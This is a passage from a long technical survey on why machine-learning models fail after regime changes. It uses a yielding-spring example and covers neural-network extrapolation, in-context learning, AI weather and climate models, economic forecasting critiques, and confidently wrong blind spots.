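Two further tendencies make a correct solution hard to reach. First, at the small initial weights that practitioners normally use, every trajectory of an untrained network ended at the same rest point. Larger initial weights produced several attractors, but those networks were almost impossible to train, so training starts from networks with a single attractor. Second, solutions that covered both basins lay in narrower valleys of the loss than those that covered one, and gradient descent with random batches tends to settle in wide valleys. Wide valleys usually go with good generalisation, although researchers dispute how reliable that link is. Here, the solutions in wider valleys generalised worse.

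These findings explain why training tends towards one kind of wrong answer. Removing that tendency would not make the old data informative about the new regime, and deliberately biasing training towards models with several attractors would help only where the real system has several.

A large network can also fail to learn a component that is present in the data but rare. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* examined 20 image classifiers that had the same design but different random starting weights and training samples. The more images contained a given feature, the more of the networks had learned it. A term that affects only a handful of old observations may be identifiable in principle and still be absent from the trained model.

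### How networks continue beyond their data

If old data do not determine how predictions continue beyond them, the network's design and training procedure do. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of a plain two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any straight path away from the origin, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and very small training steps. In experiments with ordinary ReLU networks of various depths and widths, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range, and the predictions became straight almost as soon as they left it.

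This behaviour matters even when the data include part of the new component. Suppose the old loads on the spring had reached x = 2, so the data included some yielding. At x = 2, the true relation has a value of 7 and a slope of 8. A network trained on these data learns a good approximation to the curve within their range, but not its formula. If it continues at the same slope, it predicts 15 at x = 3, where the true value is 18, and 31 at x = 5, where the true value is 58. An analyst who fits a + bx + c·max(0, x−1)² to the same data gets both values right.

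Xu and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network recovers a linear relation everywhere if the training inputs extend in all directions from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, the errors became much larger. A control parameter that never varied in the training data poses the same obstacle. Other activation functions worked when the designer had chosen in advance a nonlinearity that resembled the target. Networks with tanh units extrapolated tanh, and two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic. Four-layer networks with squaring units did not, because extra layers introduce higher powers.

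Rocha and colleagues repeated the exercise with activations now in common use. They trained networks with 64 hidden units on y = x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it has at the edge of the training range, so it predicts about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is standard in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, but a network can combine units that rise in opposite directions, and the trained network's output grew along straight lines on both sides. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

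The sigmoid network's error keeps growing with the target because its output is bounded. At x = 200 the error is almost 40,000, slightly larger than the GELU network's. The preprint's description of the sigmoid network's failure as gentler is based on the mistaken claim that its error is bounded.

Another of its experiments varied the number of training points for a ReLU network with 12 hidden units, which can bend in at most 12 places. As the number of points rose from 5 to 150, the largest error inside the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The additional data mostly moved the bends, and only to improve the fit where the data lay.

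#### Reversion to a constant

Predictions can also level off instead of growing in a straight line. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) examined networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended towards a constant, close to the one that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that loss-minimising constant is the frequency of each label in the training set. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

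Measurements inside the networks suggested a mechanism. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output came mostly from the biases, the fixed offsets that each layer adds regardless of the input. Together, these offsets gave roughly the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

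Rocha and colleagues argue that the two patterns belong to different settings. A classifier's outputs are probabilities and cannot grow without limit, and many large networks also rescale their internal signals. A network that predicts an unrestricted number from a few inputs has neither constraint. This division seems reasonable, but neither pattern supplies the missing term. For the spring, the best constant on the old data is 1, and its error after the shift would be about 71, compared with 28.8 for the line 2x.

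The preprint concludes from such cases that a model generalises beyond its training data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated that data. This is convincing as a condition for being right at any distance from the training data, but too strict as a condition for being useful, because the preprint's own GELU network stayed tolerably close to the parabola over the range tested, out to x = 6.

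### Transformers and functions absent from pretraining

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. This seems to offer a way to avoid the problem, since the prompt can contain observations from the new regime.

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested the idea on transformers with 9.5 million weights. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of an unknown function and ended with an input whose output the model had to predict. In one experiment, half of the pretraining functions were linear in all 20 input variables and half depended on only two of them. The model predicted about as well on each kind as a model trained only on that kind. It had learned to recognise the kind of function from the prompt,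 and needed almost no extra examples to do so.

The same ability failed on functions outside the pretraining mixture. A model pretrained on straight lines and on sine waves, but not on sums of the two, fitted either one well. When the prompt came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions became erratic unless one part dominated.

The prompts in that experiment consisted of labelled observations from the new function, so the model did not fail for lack of post-shift data. Its weights were fixed, and pretraining had in effect given it a hypothesis class that did not contain the sum. The limit came from the pretraining data, not the architecture. In earlier work that Yadlowsky and colleagues build on, transformers of this type learned decision trees and small neural networks from prompts after pretraining on functions of those kinds.

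The model also predicted poorly on functions that were possible but very rare in pretraining. The frequencies of the sine waves averaged 1, and a frequency above 5 would occur about once in 44 million draws. Predictions were good for common frequencies and worsened sharply for rarer ones.

These were small models of simple functions, and language models now train on far more varied data, so we can't infer the limits of today's models from these results. The results do show that a model's ability to choose among familiar functions is not evidence that it can construct unfamiliar ones.

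### Orbits without a force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind its data. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of force vectors, which Newton's law gives directly from the positions and masses. Its force predictions were poor. The formula they found to match those predictions looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas.

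The test is meant to reveal a model's assumptions through how it generalizes from a little data. Vafa and colleagues repeatedly fine-tune a model on small artificial datasets in which the outcome depends only on the true state of the system, such as relative positions and velocities. A model that has learned to rely on that state should give similar predictions for similar states. The orbit model did so only weakly. In the board game Othello, models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the full arrangement of the board.

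Training on orbits alone does little to make a model learn forces. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse. Kepler's geometric description and Newton's law predict such paths equally well, and their predictions differ only in situations the data did not include, such as when a second heavy body passes by. Training the model on enough force vectors, which are a new kind of outcome, would presumably teach it Newton's law, but the experiment shows that learning to predict orbits accurately had not brought the model close to that law.

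#### What changed the answer

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to design choices. The original model divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code instead of using coordinates as numbers, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. After training on 20 billion tokens, it had done so only roughly. The best linear fit from its codes to true position explained 86% of the variation. A circular orbit was a blurred cloud in the model's representation, which made it hard to learn a law that depends on distance.

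More data did help with this part of the problem. In small experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of position fell as D^−1.15 and rose as V^1.33, where D is the amount of data and V the number of bins. Ten times as many bins therefore required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. At larger scales, the gains from more data slowed, but using fewer bins still helped a lot. The positions of the bins were identifiable from the data throughout, so the error behaved like estimation error.

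Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs to keep small errors from building up. With a long window of past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the path and continued it. When they restricted the window to the immediate past, its internal representations contained the gravitational force. The architecture could represent both solutions, and the length of the window determined which one it learned.

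Liu and colleagues call this a simple and general assumption, and it is much weaker than writing the force law into the model. It still builds in part of the answer, because in Newtonian mechanics the recent path is enough to determine the next position. The assumption would be wrong for a spring that has yielded, because the metal keeps a permanent stretch and its length depends on the heaviest load it has ever carried. A force-based orbit model can also fail after a regime change. If its training data contained only one sun, the data would provide no basis for predicting the pull of a second.

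### When more examples make predictions worse

In the straight-line example, extra old data stopped helping but did little harm. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) describes cases in which such data make predictions steadily worse. Its models are correctly specified, because the class contains the linear relations that hold before and after the change, which differ only in their coefficients. The result therefore concerns the selection gap rather than a missing component.

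For inputs that are equally variable in every direction, the boundary between help and harm is simple. Let κ be the length of the new coefficient vector divided by that of the old one, and θ the angle between them. With the best ridge penalty for the old regime, more old data help if

κ·cos θ > ½

and hurt if the product is below ½. The rule follows from comparing no data with unlimited data. With no data, ridge regression predicts zero, and its error is κ² in units of the old signal. With unlimited data, it has learned the old coefficients, and its error is 1 − 2κ·cos θ + κ². If the old relation is y = 2x and the new one is y = 0.8x, then κ is 0.4. For inputs with variance 1, the error is 0.64 without data and 1.44 with unlimited data.

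Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on transformers that had learned to do linear regression from prompts with 32 input variables. The examples in the prompt followed the old relation, but the final query followed the new one. Longer prompts improved the prediction when the shift was weak but worsened it when the shift was strong, in close agreement with the theory. Classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing behaved similarly when many features of the test images were no longer linked to the labels. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the error can fall and then rise as data accumulate, or rise and then fall.

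A missing component can cause the same harm, and old data do not show whether it will. If the spring's curve bends upwards, learning the line 2x from old data reduces the post-shift error from about 86, the error of always predicting zero, to 28.8. If the curve bends downwards by the same amount, always predicting zero has an error of only about 6, and learning 2x raises it to 28.8, almost five times as much.

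### When the training data are very broad

The strongest reason to expect large networks to do better is that their training data may already cover the new regime, not that they are more flexible. A network trained on thousands of springs, many of them loaded until they yielded, could learn how stretching under light loads relates to yielding under heavy ones. It could then use light-load measurements of a new spring to make a sensible forecast of how it behaves under heavy loads. An engineer's prior allowed the same kind of forecast earlier by linking b to c, and we can check such a link against records from other springs.

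For such a network, "pre-shift" no longer has a single meaning, because heavy loads are new for this spring but already appear in the model's training data. Its success depends on whether the component was active anywhere in that data, under conditions similar enough for the model to detect it. Yadlowsky and colleagues' results support this optimism within the mixture they used, where the transformer selected between kinds of function almost as well as the best possible method. It began to fail on functions that the mixture did not cover.

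Broad training data do not help with a component that was inactive in all of them, such as the effect of a law not yet passed or of an alloy no one has made. Breadth also makes failure harder to predict. The developers of a very large model can rarely list every relation its training data contain, so the model may succeed on an apparently new problem because the data include a close match. If it fails, the component may have been absent from the data or too rare for the model to learn.

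Scores on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks whose puzzles are meant to be new to the solver, rose steeply in 2026. High scores are evidence against the view that the systems tested can only repeat what they have seen, because the solver has to find a new rule for each puzzle. But the puzzles either show worked examples of the rule or let the solver act and observe the result. Both count as post-shift data with outcomes, so a high score shows that a system needs very little of such data.

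The scores give no information about cases where nobody has yet observed the new regime. A correct answer also doesn't always mean that the solver found the rule. Lee and colleagues, cited by Rocha and colleagues, scored the steps as well as the answers on ARC-AGI and found that models with the correct final grid often failed the intermediate steps that should have led to it. In a test closer to the spring example, researchers would withhold every example of one component, check that nothing like it occurs in the training data, and ask for predictions where it becomes active.

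## How does the failure show up in weather, climate and economic models?

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a real forecasting model. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the historical record contains no example. Sun and colleagues created artificial gray swans by deleting the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data.

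Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step for longer forecasts. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Strong cyclones have low pressure at sea level, so for one version of the 1979–2015 data they removed every moment when the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version of the same size, they kept the strong cyclones and removed other moments at random. They also made two versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each version and five on the complete data.

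The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. Networks trained on the complete or control data forecast them fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. For networks trained without strong cyclones, the typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a cyclone that was already strong, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They still matched the other networks on global weather, cyclone paths and the strength of weaker cyclones.

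The same architecture forecasts Category 5 cyclones when its training data include strong cyclones, so the hypothesis class contains the component and the original data lacked it. Most of the extra error is therefore selection gap. The control networks rule out the smaller sample as the cause.

Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean helped networks predict those in another. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted intensification for all 13 Category 5 cyclones there, and for 3 of them did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Training on storms outside the tropics did not help, although many of them have equally low pressures. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, and the relation between wind and pressure differs between the two. A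 network can apparently apply what it learned in one region to another if the same physics operates in both.

### A record in one place may be familiar elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm over Dubai dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The largest amount there in the training data of the AI models GraphCast, AIFS and FuXi was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi predicted less than 33 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

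Storms of the same type had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues tested whether GraphCast relied on those storms by capping their rainfall at 30 mm and fine-tuning the model on the altered data. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly. They call this transfer from other regions translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker events in the same place.

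Capping rainfall is a less clean test of extrapolation than deleting storms, because a network trained on the capped data learns that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. That would lower its forecast even if it could extrapolate. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed strong storms without supplying false outcomes. For Dubai, the component was absent from the local data but present in the global data, and the original forecasts show that the hypothesis class could express it.

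A model can fail even when its hypothesis class and training data both contain the relevant component. Sun and colleagues also examined five storms outside the tropics that brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data contained a storm of the same type with 126 mm, yet its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the rarity of such storms and part to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail. Spectral bias is an optimisation error, so it can cause this kind of failure.

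### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

A global assessment by Zhongwei Zhang and others (2026) seemed to show that AI models fail whenever weather goes beyond the historical record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this assessment, the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken, and by how much. The errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. A physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did better.

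Van Velthoven and colleagues object that this pattern can appear without any failure to extrapolate. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature three days from now is normally distributed around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The ideal forecast is then 38°C. When the record is broken, the temperature averages about 41°C, so the ideal forecast looks 3°C too low. For temperatures above 42°C, the apparent error grows to almost 5°C. The ECMWF forecast is a single simulated future rather than an average, so it reaches such extremes more often.

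Evaluating forecasts only when a record was broken also ignores false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with the ECMWF forecast on the same records and found that the ranking depended on the score. The physics-based forecast tended to score better when only observed extremes counted, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also covered false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing extremes, and the physics-based model by predicting too many. These differences came mainly from how strong or frequent the predicted extremes were, rather than from how well the models distinguished dangerous situations from ordinary ones.

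Ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread represents uncertainty, allow a fairer comparison because they can give a record some probability even if their average stays below it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI ensembles on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, they scored 21% and 24% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a record would be broken. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of the observed records lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still had better overall scores.

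Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on thresholds even further beyond the records. Two days ahead, their advantage over physics-based forecasts for heat grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two local standard deviations above it. However, only 28 observations in the test exceeded the higher threshold, and they may come from just a few heatwaves. Much of the advantage came from avoiding false alarms. On those 28 observations, forecasts from WeatherNext 2, a leading AI ensemble, were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The results for wind were mixed. Three of the four AI ensembles also generally lost their advantage at the old heat record when the researchers used ECMWF's operational analyses as the truth instead of ERA5.

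These results suggest that AI models can forecast beyond local records, but they do not show that the models can extrapolate to a new component. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a new local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in the training data. A stricter test would be to delete those conditions and retrain, as in the cyclone experiment.

#### When the recorded outcomes are themselves too weak

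Data can also lack a component because the measurements do not capture it. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 cyclones it could score in 2025, the AI ensemble FGN located the storm better than ECMWF's ensemble did, but FGN's peak winds tended to be too weak. FGN first trained on ERA5, which also underestimates these winds, and its predicted intensities remained close to those in ERA5 even after fine-tuning on operational data. More years of ERA5 would add more cyclones whose winds are underestimated.

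*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system trained on both atmospheric analyses and a dedicated cyclone database. It predicted intensity better than specialised regional models, although its inputs were much coarser. This suggests that earlier global AI models needed accurate outcomes to learn from, rather than finer inputs. But the comparison is between complete systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the database.

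### Learned cloud processes in a warmer climate

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells perhaps 100 km wide, too large to simulate individual clouds. It therefore needs a formula, called a parametrisation, for the heating and drying that clouds and other small-scale processes cause within each cell. Researchers can train a neural network on detailed simulations to supply this formula. The regime change in this case is global warming.

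Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, review several earlier failures. One neural network did well in climates 1 to 2°C warmer than its training climate but made large errors at 4°C. Forcing such a network to conserve energy and mass did not solve the problem. A random forest, which predicts from the most similar training examples, did poorly in the tropics of a climate 6.5°C warmer. Other learned models kept working in a warmer climate, possibly because they relied on wind or current speeds, whose distributions barely changed.

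Much of the difficulty comes from the choice of inputs. The most water vapour that air can hold rises by about 7% per degree, so 8°C of warming raises it by roughly 70%, and a network that takes the amount of vapour as an input must extrapolate. Beucler and colleagues replace this input with relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a fraction of the maximum, which stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate. They also replace temperature with a measure of how buoyant a rising parcel of air would be. If clouds respond to the new inputs the same way in every climate, data from the cold climate already cover most of the conditions in the warm one.

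In their main test, Beucler and colleagues trained on simulations with surface temperatures 4°C below a present-day reference and tested on simulations 4°C above it. They report that the rescaled inputs preserved high accuracy across climates in three atmospheric models, although in one the test climate was only 4°C warmer than the training climate. They chose the rescaling beforehand from physical knowledge and did not let the network adjust it.

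For the cloud processes, the training data lacked the needed information, not the hypothesis class. Several groups had recommended training on more than one climate, which makes sense only if the network can represent the warm climate once it has the data. The rescaling adds the same kind of information from outside the data by specifying which differences between climates do not matter.

Beucler and colleagues leave carbon dioxide and all other greenhouse gases except water vapour out of the inputs, so the network cannot express how heating depends directly on their concentrations. A network also has little opportunity to learn that dependence from the simulations, which differ in the surface temperatures the researchers prescribed. The researchers acknowledge that projecting climate change involves more processes than their test covers.

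Later work confirms that rescaling helps but has limits. The accuracy figures in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* describe the network on its own, but in a running climate model the network's errors alter the weather it receives as its next input. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024) ran networks inside a climate model and found that design choices, such as using relative humidity as an input, improved results in an unfamiliar warmer climate but could not replace training on several climates. *CERA* (2025), which uses the rescaled inputs as a benchmark for another method, leaves out radiative heating because it is unclear whether the same inputs would be invariant for it. An analyst may therefore need a separate physical argument for each process.

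### Economists described the problem first

Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists estimated equations from past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relations the equations describe. Accurate short-term forecasts under the old policy are no evidence that an equation will predict the effects of a new one.

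For example, suppose that output rises above its normal level only when inflation exceeds what people expected:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation) + noise.

While the central bank keeps inflation near 2%, people expect 2%. The term for expected inflation then always equals −1, so a regression of output on inflation absorbs it into the intercept and finds an output gap of 0.5 × inflation − 1. This equation implies that raising average inflation to 6% would lift output by 2 points, but once people expect 6%, the average gain is zero.

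If expected inflation had always been 2%, adding it to the regression would not help, because a constant column duplicates the intercept. The old data therefore lack this component, whether or not the analyst includes it in the class. After the change, a straight line is again correct, but with an intercept of −3. Refitting the same equation to new data would remove the whole error, a selection gap of 2² = 4. If policy kept changing and expectations changed with it, no single line would fit, and the equation would also need the missing variable.

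In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) and related work, Michael Clements and David Hendry identified location shifts as the main cause of systematic forecast failure. A location shift is a change in the long-run average to which a variable tends to return. A new policy can cause one, but so can an oil shock or a change in technology.

A standard forecasting equation shows why these shifts matter so much:

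next value = m + 0.8 × (current value − m) + noise,

where m is the long-run average. Suppose m rises from 2 to 7 and the economy settles around the new average. The old equation keeps predicting a return towards 2, so when the current value is 7 it forecasts 6. Its errors average 1 in the same direction every period. If the noise has variance 1, this doubles the mean squared error. By contrast, if the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and m stays the same, the errors average zero and the mean squared error rises by only 12%.

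Clements and Hendry also stressed that a misspecified equation need not forecast worse than it fitted the past, as long as nothing shifts. The same is true of the straight line for the spring. In the example with m, the same class contains the right equation after the shift, so only data from after the shift are missing. But an analyst who fits one equation to the whole history needs an extra term for the shift, because no single value of m suits both periods.

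### Calm and crisis in the stock market

A model can get worse because a difficult regime becomes more common, even if neither its class nor its data lack a component. Poudel, whose lower bound for training on calm periods appeared earlier, studied this cause with daily prices for ten stock indices from North America, Europe and Asia between 2000 and 2025. A statistical model labelled each day as calm or crisis based on returns and recent volatility. Five kinds of predictor, from logistic regression to a small neural network, then forecast whether the index would rise or fall the next day. Poudel trained each predictor on eight years of data and tested it on the next two, which gave 84 test windows.

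For each window, Poudel computed a penalty by multiplying two numbers. One is the difference between the shares of crisis days in the training and test periods, and the other measures how easily a classifier can tell calm days from crisis days. When Poudel used the actual crisis share of the test period, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the change in error (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801). A forecaster cannot know that share in advance. When Poudel estimated it from the training data, the correlation dropped to 0.084, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

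The first correlation is less impressive than it looks. Poudel calculated the change in error by weighting the test period's calm and crisis error rates by the two crisis shares, rather than by comparing errors in the training and test periods. By the identity given earlier, this equals the difference in shares times the difference between the two error rates. The penalty is also a multiple of the difference in shares, and its other factor was almost constant at 0.93, so the two quantities would correlate even if the difference between the error rates were random. If the difference between the error rates varied independently of the difference in shares, and both were lognormal with equal spread on a logarithmic scale, the rank correlation would be about 0.69.

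The second correlation is also hard to interpret, because the estimate from training data is the probability that a crisis begins the next day, whereas the test period lasts two years. If a crisis begins on 1% of calm days and ends on 3% of crisis days, crisis days make up 25% of all days in the long run. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of 1% is then a poor guide to the share of crisis days over two years.

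The separability score of 0.93 means that the classifier identified the regime correctly about 96% of the time. This is unsurprising because its inputs, past returns and volatility, were much the same quantities that defined the regimes. Poudel's broader conclusion is that crises are easy to recognise but hard to predict. This is plausible, but the test supports only the first claim well.

None of this shows that the predictors lacked a term. Even the best possible predictor may make more mistakes in a crisis because prices are noisier. If it were wrong on 45% of calm days and 49% of crisis days, raising the share of crisis days from 20% to 50% would increase its error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Neither a richer hypothesis class nor more crisis data could prevent this increase.

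### Retraining twice to tell the causes apart

Once outcomes from the new regime are available, an analyst can separate the main causes of error by retraining. The analyst refits the same class to post-shift data, fits a richer class to the same data, and tests both models and the original on further post-shift observations. The drop in error from the original model to the refitted one is mostly the selection gap, plus any estimation error that the refit removes. The drop from the refitted model to the richer one shows how much approximation error the richer class removes.

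The table shows the test applied to straight lines, with 100 post-shift observations for each refit. The errors include noise with a variance of 1. In the first two rows, the old line was fitted to 10,000 pre-shift observations, and the richer class contains the new term. In the last row, the true relation is y = 2x throughout, but the old line was fitted to only 32 observations.

| What causes the error | Old line | Refitted line | Richer class |
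|---|---|---|---|
| Curved term, 3·max(0, x−1)² | 29.8 | 1.84 | 1.03 |
| Oscillating term, 3·sin(20πx) above x = 1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 1.03 |
| Too few old observations | 2.1 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

A large first drop does not prove that the class contains the new term. In the first row, only the second drop, from 1.84 to 1.03, shows that something was still missing after the refit.

The first and last rows both improve greatly after the first refit, so the analyst should also vary the amount of old data to tell them apart. Doubling the old sample roughly halves the extra error in the last row but leaves it almost unchanged in the first. To check for a change in the mix of regimes, the analyst can compare the error within each regime before and after the change. If the error is stable on both calm days and crisis days, only the proportions of those days have changed.

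A small second drop is harder to interpret. The richer class may contain the wrong terms, or it may need more data than the analyst has. With neural networks, training may also fail to find a good function that the class contains, as seems to happen with GraphCast and very heavy rain. The analyst can then try changing only the training procedure. Retraining from random weights is also safer than fine-tuning, because the old data may still influence a fine-tuned model, as they seem to have done with cyclone winds.

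The cyclone experiment amounts to the first retraining, and it controls for sample size. Sun and colleagues did not do the second, so it remains unclear whether a richer class would remove the error that persists with complete data. One error it might remove is FourCastNet's failure to reproduce the balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone, which occurred whether or not the training data included strong cyclones.

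The test also depends on having enough post-shift outcomes. Five to seven Category 5 cyclones occur in an average year, but severe financial crises are much rarer. Outcomes for a climate several degrees warmer come only from simulations. Retraining on them can reveal a process that the simulator contains and the network lacks, but not one that both lack.

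## How does a missing component become a blind spot?

Retraining on post-shift outcomes can show what a model lacks, but those outcomes are available only after the model has begun to fail. Until then, the people who rely on it can check only its test scores, its stated confidence and perhaps how it compares with other models. A blind spot is a region of inputs where a model is wrong but neither its test scores nor its stated confidence reveals the error. A missing component easily creates a blind spot because most of these checks depend on the same old data and hypothesis class as the model.

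### Errors made with confidence

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents, which are programs that learn to act in a simulator and then have to act in the real world. In its main example, an agent learns to drive in a simulator that contains no ambulances. The agent's description of the road has no entry for emergency vehicles, so a road with an ambulance has the same description as a road without one, and the agent drives on instead of pulling over. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the agent must choose the same action for both roads. The paper defines a blind spot as a simulator state in which the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that has the same description.

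Two simple games were used to test the idea. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The "real" version adds bad fruit that the agent should avoid, but the agent receives only the positions of the paddle and the fruit, not the fruit's type. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes, and flying high becomes dangerous near copper pipes, which the agent cannot tell from steel ones.

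The agent then received feedback from a simulated expert who could see the missing feature. One report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but a state can't be proved safe by favourable reports, however many there are. If one in 100 situations that look the same to the agent contains an ambulance, there is a 37% chance that 100 random checks include none.

The researchers used this feedback to train a second model to predict blind spots, so the agent could ask for help there. With a strict expert, a FlappyBird agent that never asked for help scored −319, and one that always asked scored 12.7. An agent that had learned its blind spots from the expert's corrections asked 21% of the time and scored −147, which closed only about half of the gap between the other two. Learning from demonstrations could backfire, because a skilled expert stays out of dangerous states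 and so reveals little about them.

The same problem occurs in classifiers. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a model's low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and its high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns", a distinction it takes from Attenberg and colleagues. In the paper's example, the training photographs show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so a model may learn to rely on colour alone and then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

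Their method looks for such errors with a limited number of label checks. It groups inputs with similar features and confidence scores, samples from every group, and then concentrates on the groups where it has found errors. On 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, it did better than checking either the model's least confident predictions or the pictures least similar to the training data.

The two kinds of blind spot need different fixes. The picture classifier also had access to features such as the shape of the nose, so its hypothesis class may well have contained a rule that works for white dogs. If so, its error is selection gap, and training on labelled pictures of white dogs would remove it. The driving agent has approximation error, which would remain however much it practised among real ambulances, unless someone added the missing feature.

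Both search methods assume that the features a model does have are related to its errors. For example, an agent that cannot recognise an ambulance might still learn to be careful around large vehicles. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without this relation, no algorithm could do better than blind search.

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) later inferred blind spots from an agent's actions. Its simulated agent could not distinguish red from green, and the method inferred the missing feature and the colour the agent probably assumed. When the agent acted erratically 30% of the time, a version of the method without a noise term wrongly attributed some of the erratic actions to additional blind spots. The opposite error, treating a missing component as noise, is common in statistical models.

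### Why prediction intervals and ensembles give no warning

Neither held-out data from the old regime nor the model's stated uncertainty can reveal that the spring yields. A straight line fitted to 10,000 old observations has a 95% prediction interval of about 2 units on either side. In the old regime, this interval contains 95% of new outcomes, so it passes any test on held-out data. Across the new regime, it contains only about 38%. At x = 3, it runs from 4 to 8, while the outcomes centre on 18. The interval barely widens beyond the old data because the formula for its width assumes that the relation is a straight line.

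Another common check is to train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an analyst fits several straight lines, each to its own sample of n old observations. The standard deviation of their predictions at x = 3 is √(76/n), by the variance formula for a fitted line. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 reduces this disagreement from 0.87 to 0.087, but the error stays at about 12.

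Adding the curved term to every model may not help. Ridge regression sets c to zero in every model, so the models still agree. Gradient descent leaves c at its starting value. If the starting values are random with a standard deviation of 1, the predictions at x = 3 have a standard deviation of 4, which would be a useful warning. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, that falls to 0.4. The disagreement depends on the analyst's choice of starting values, just as the posterior for c depends only on the prior.

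### A machine without friction

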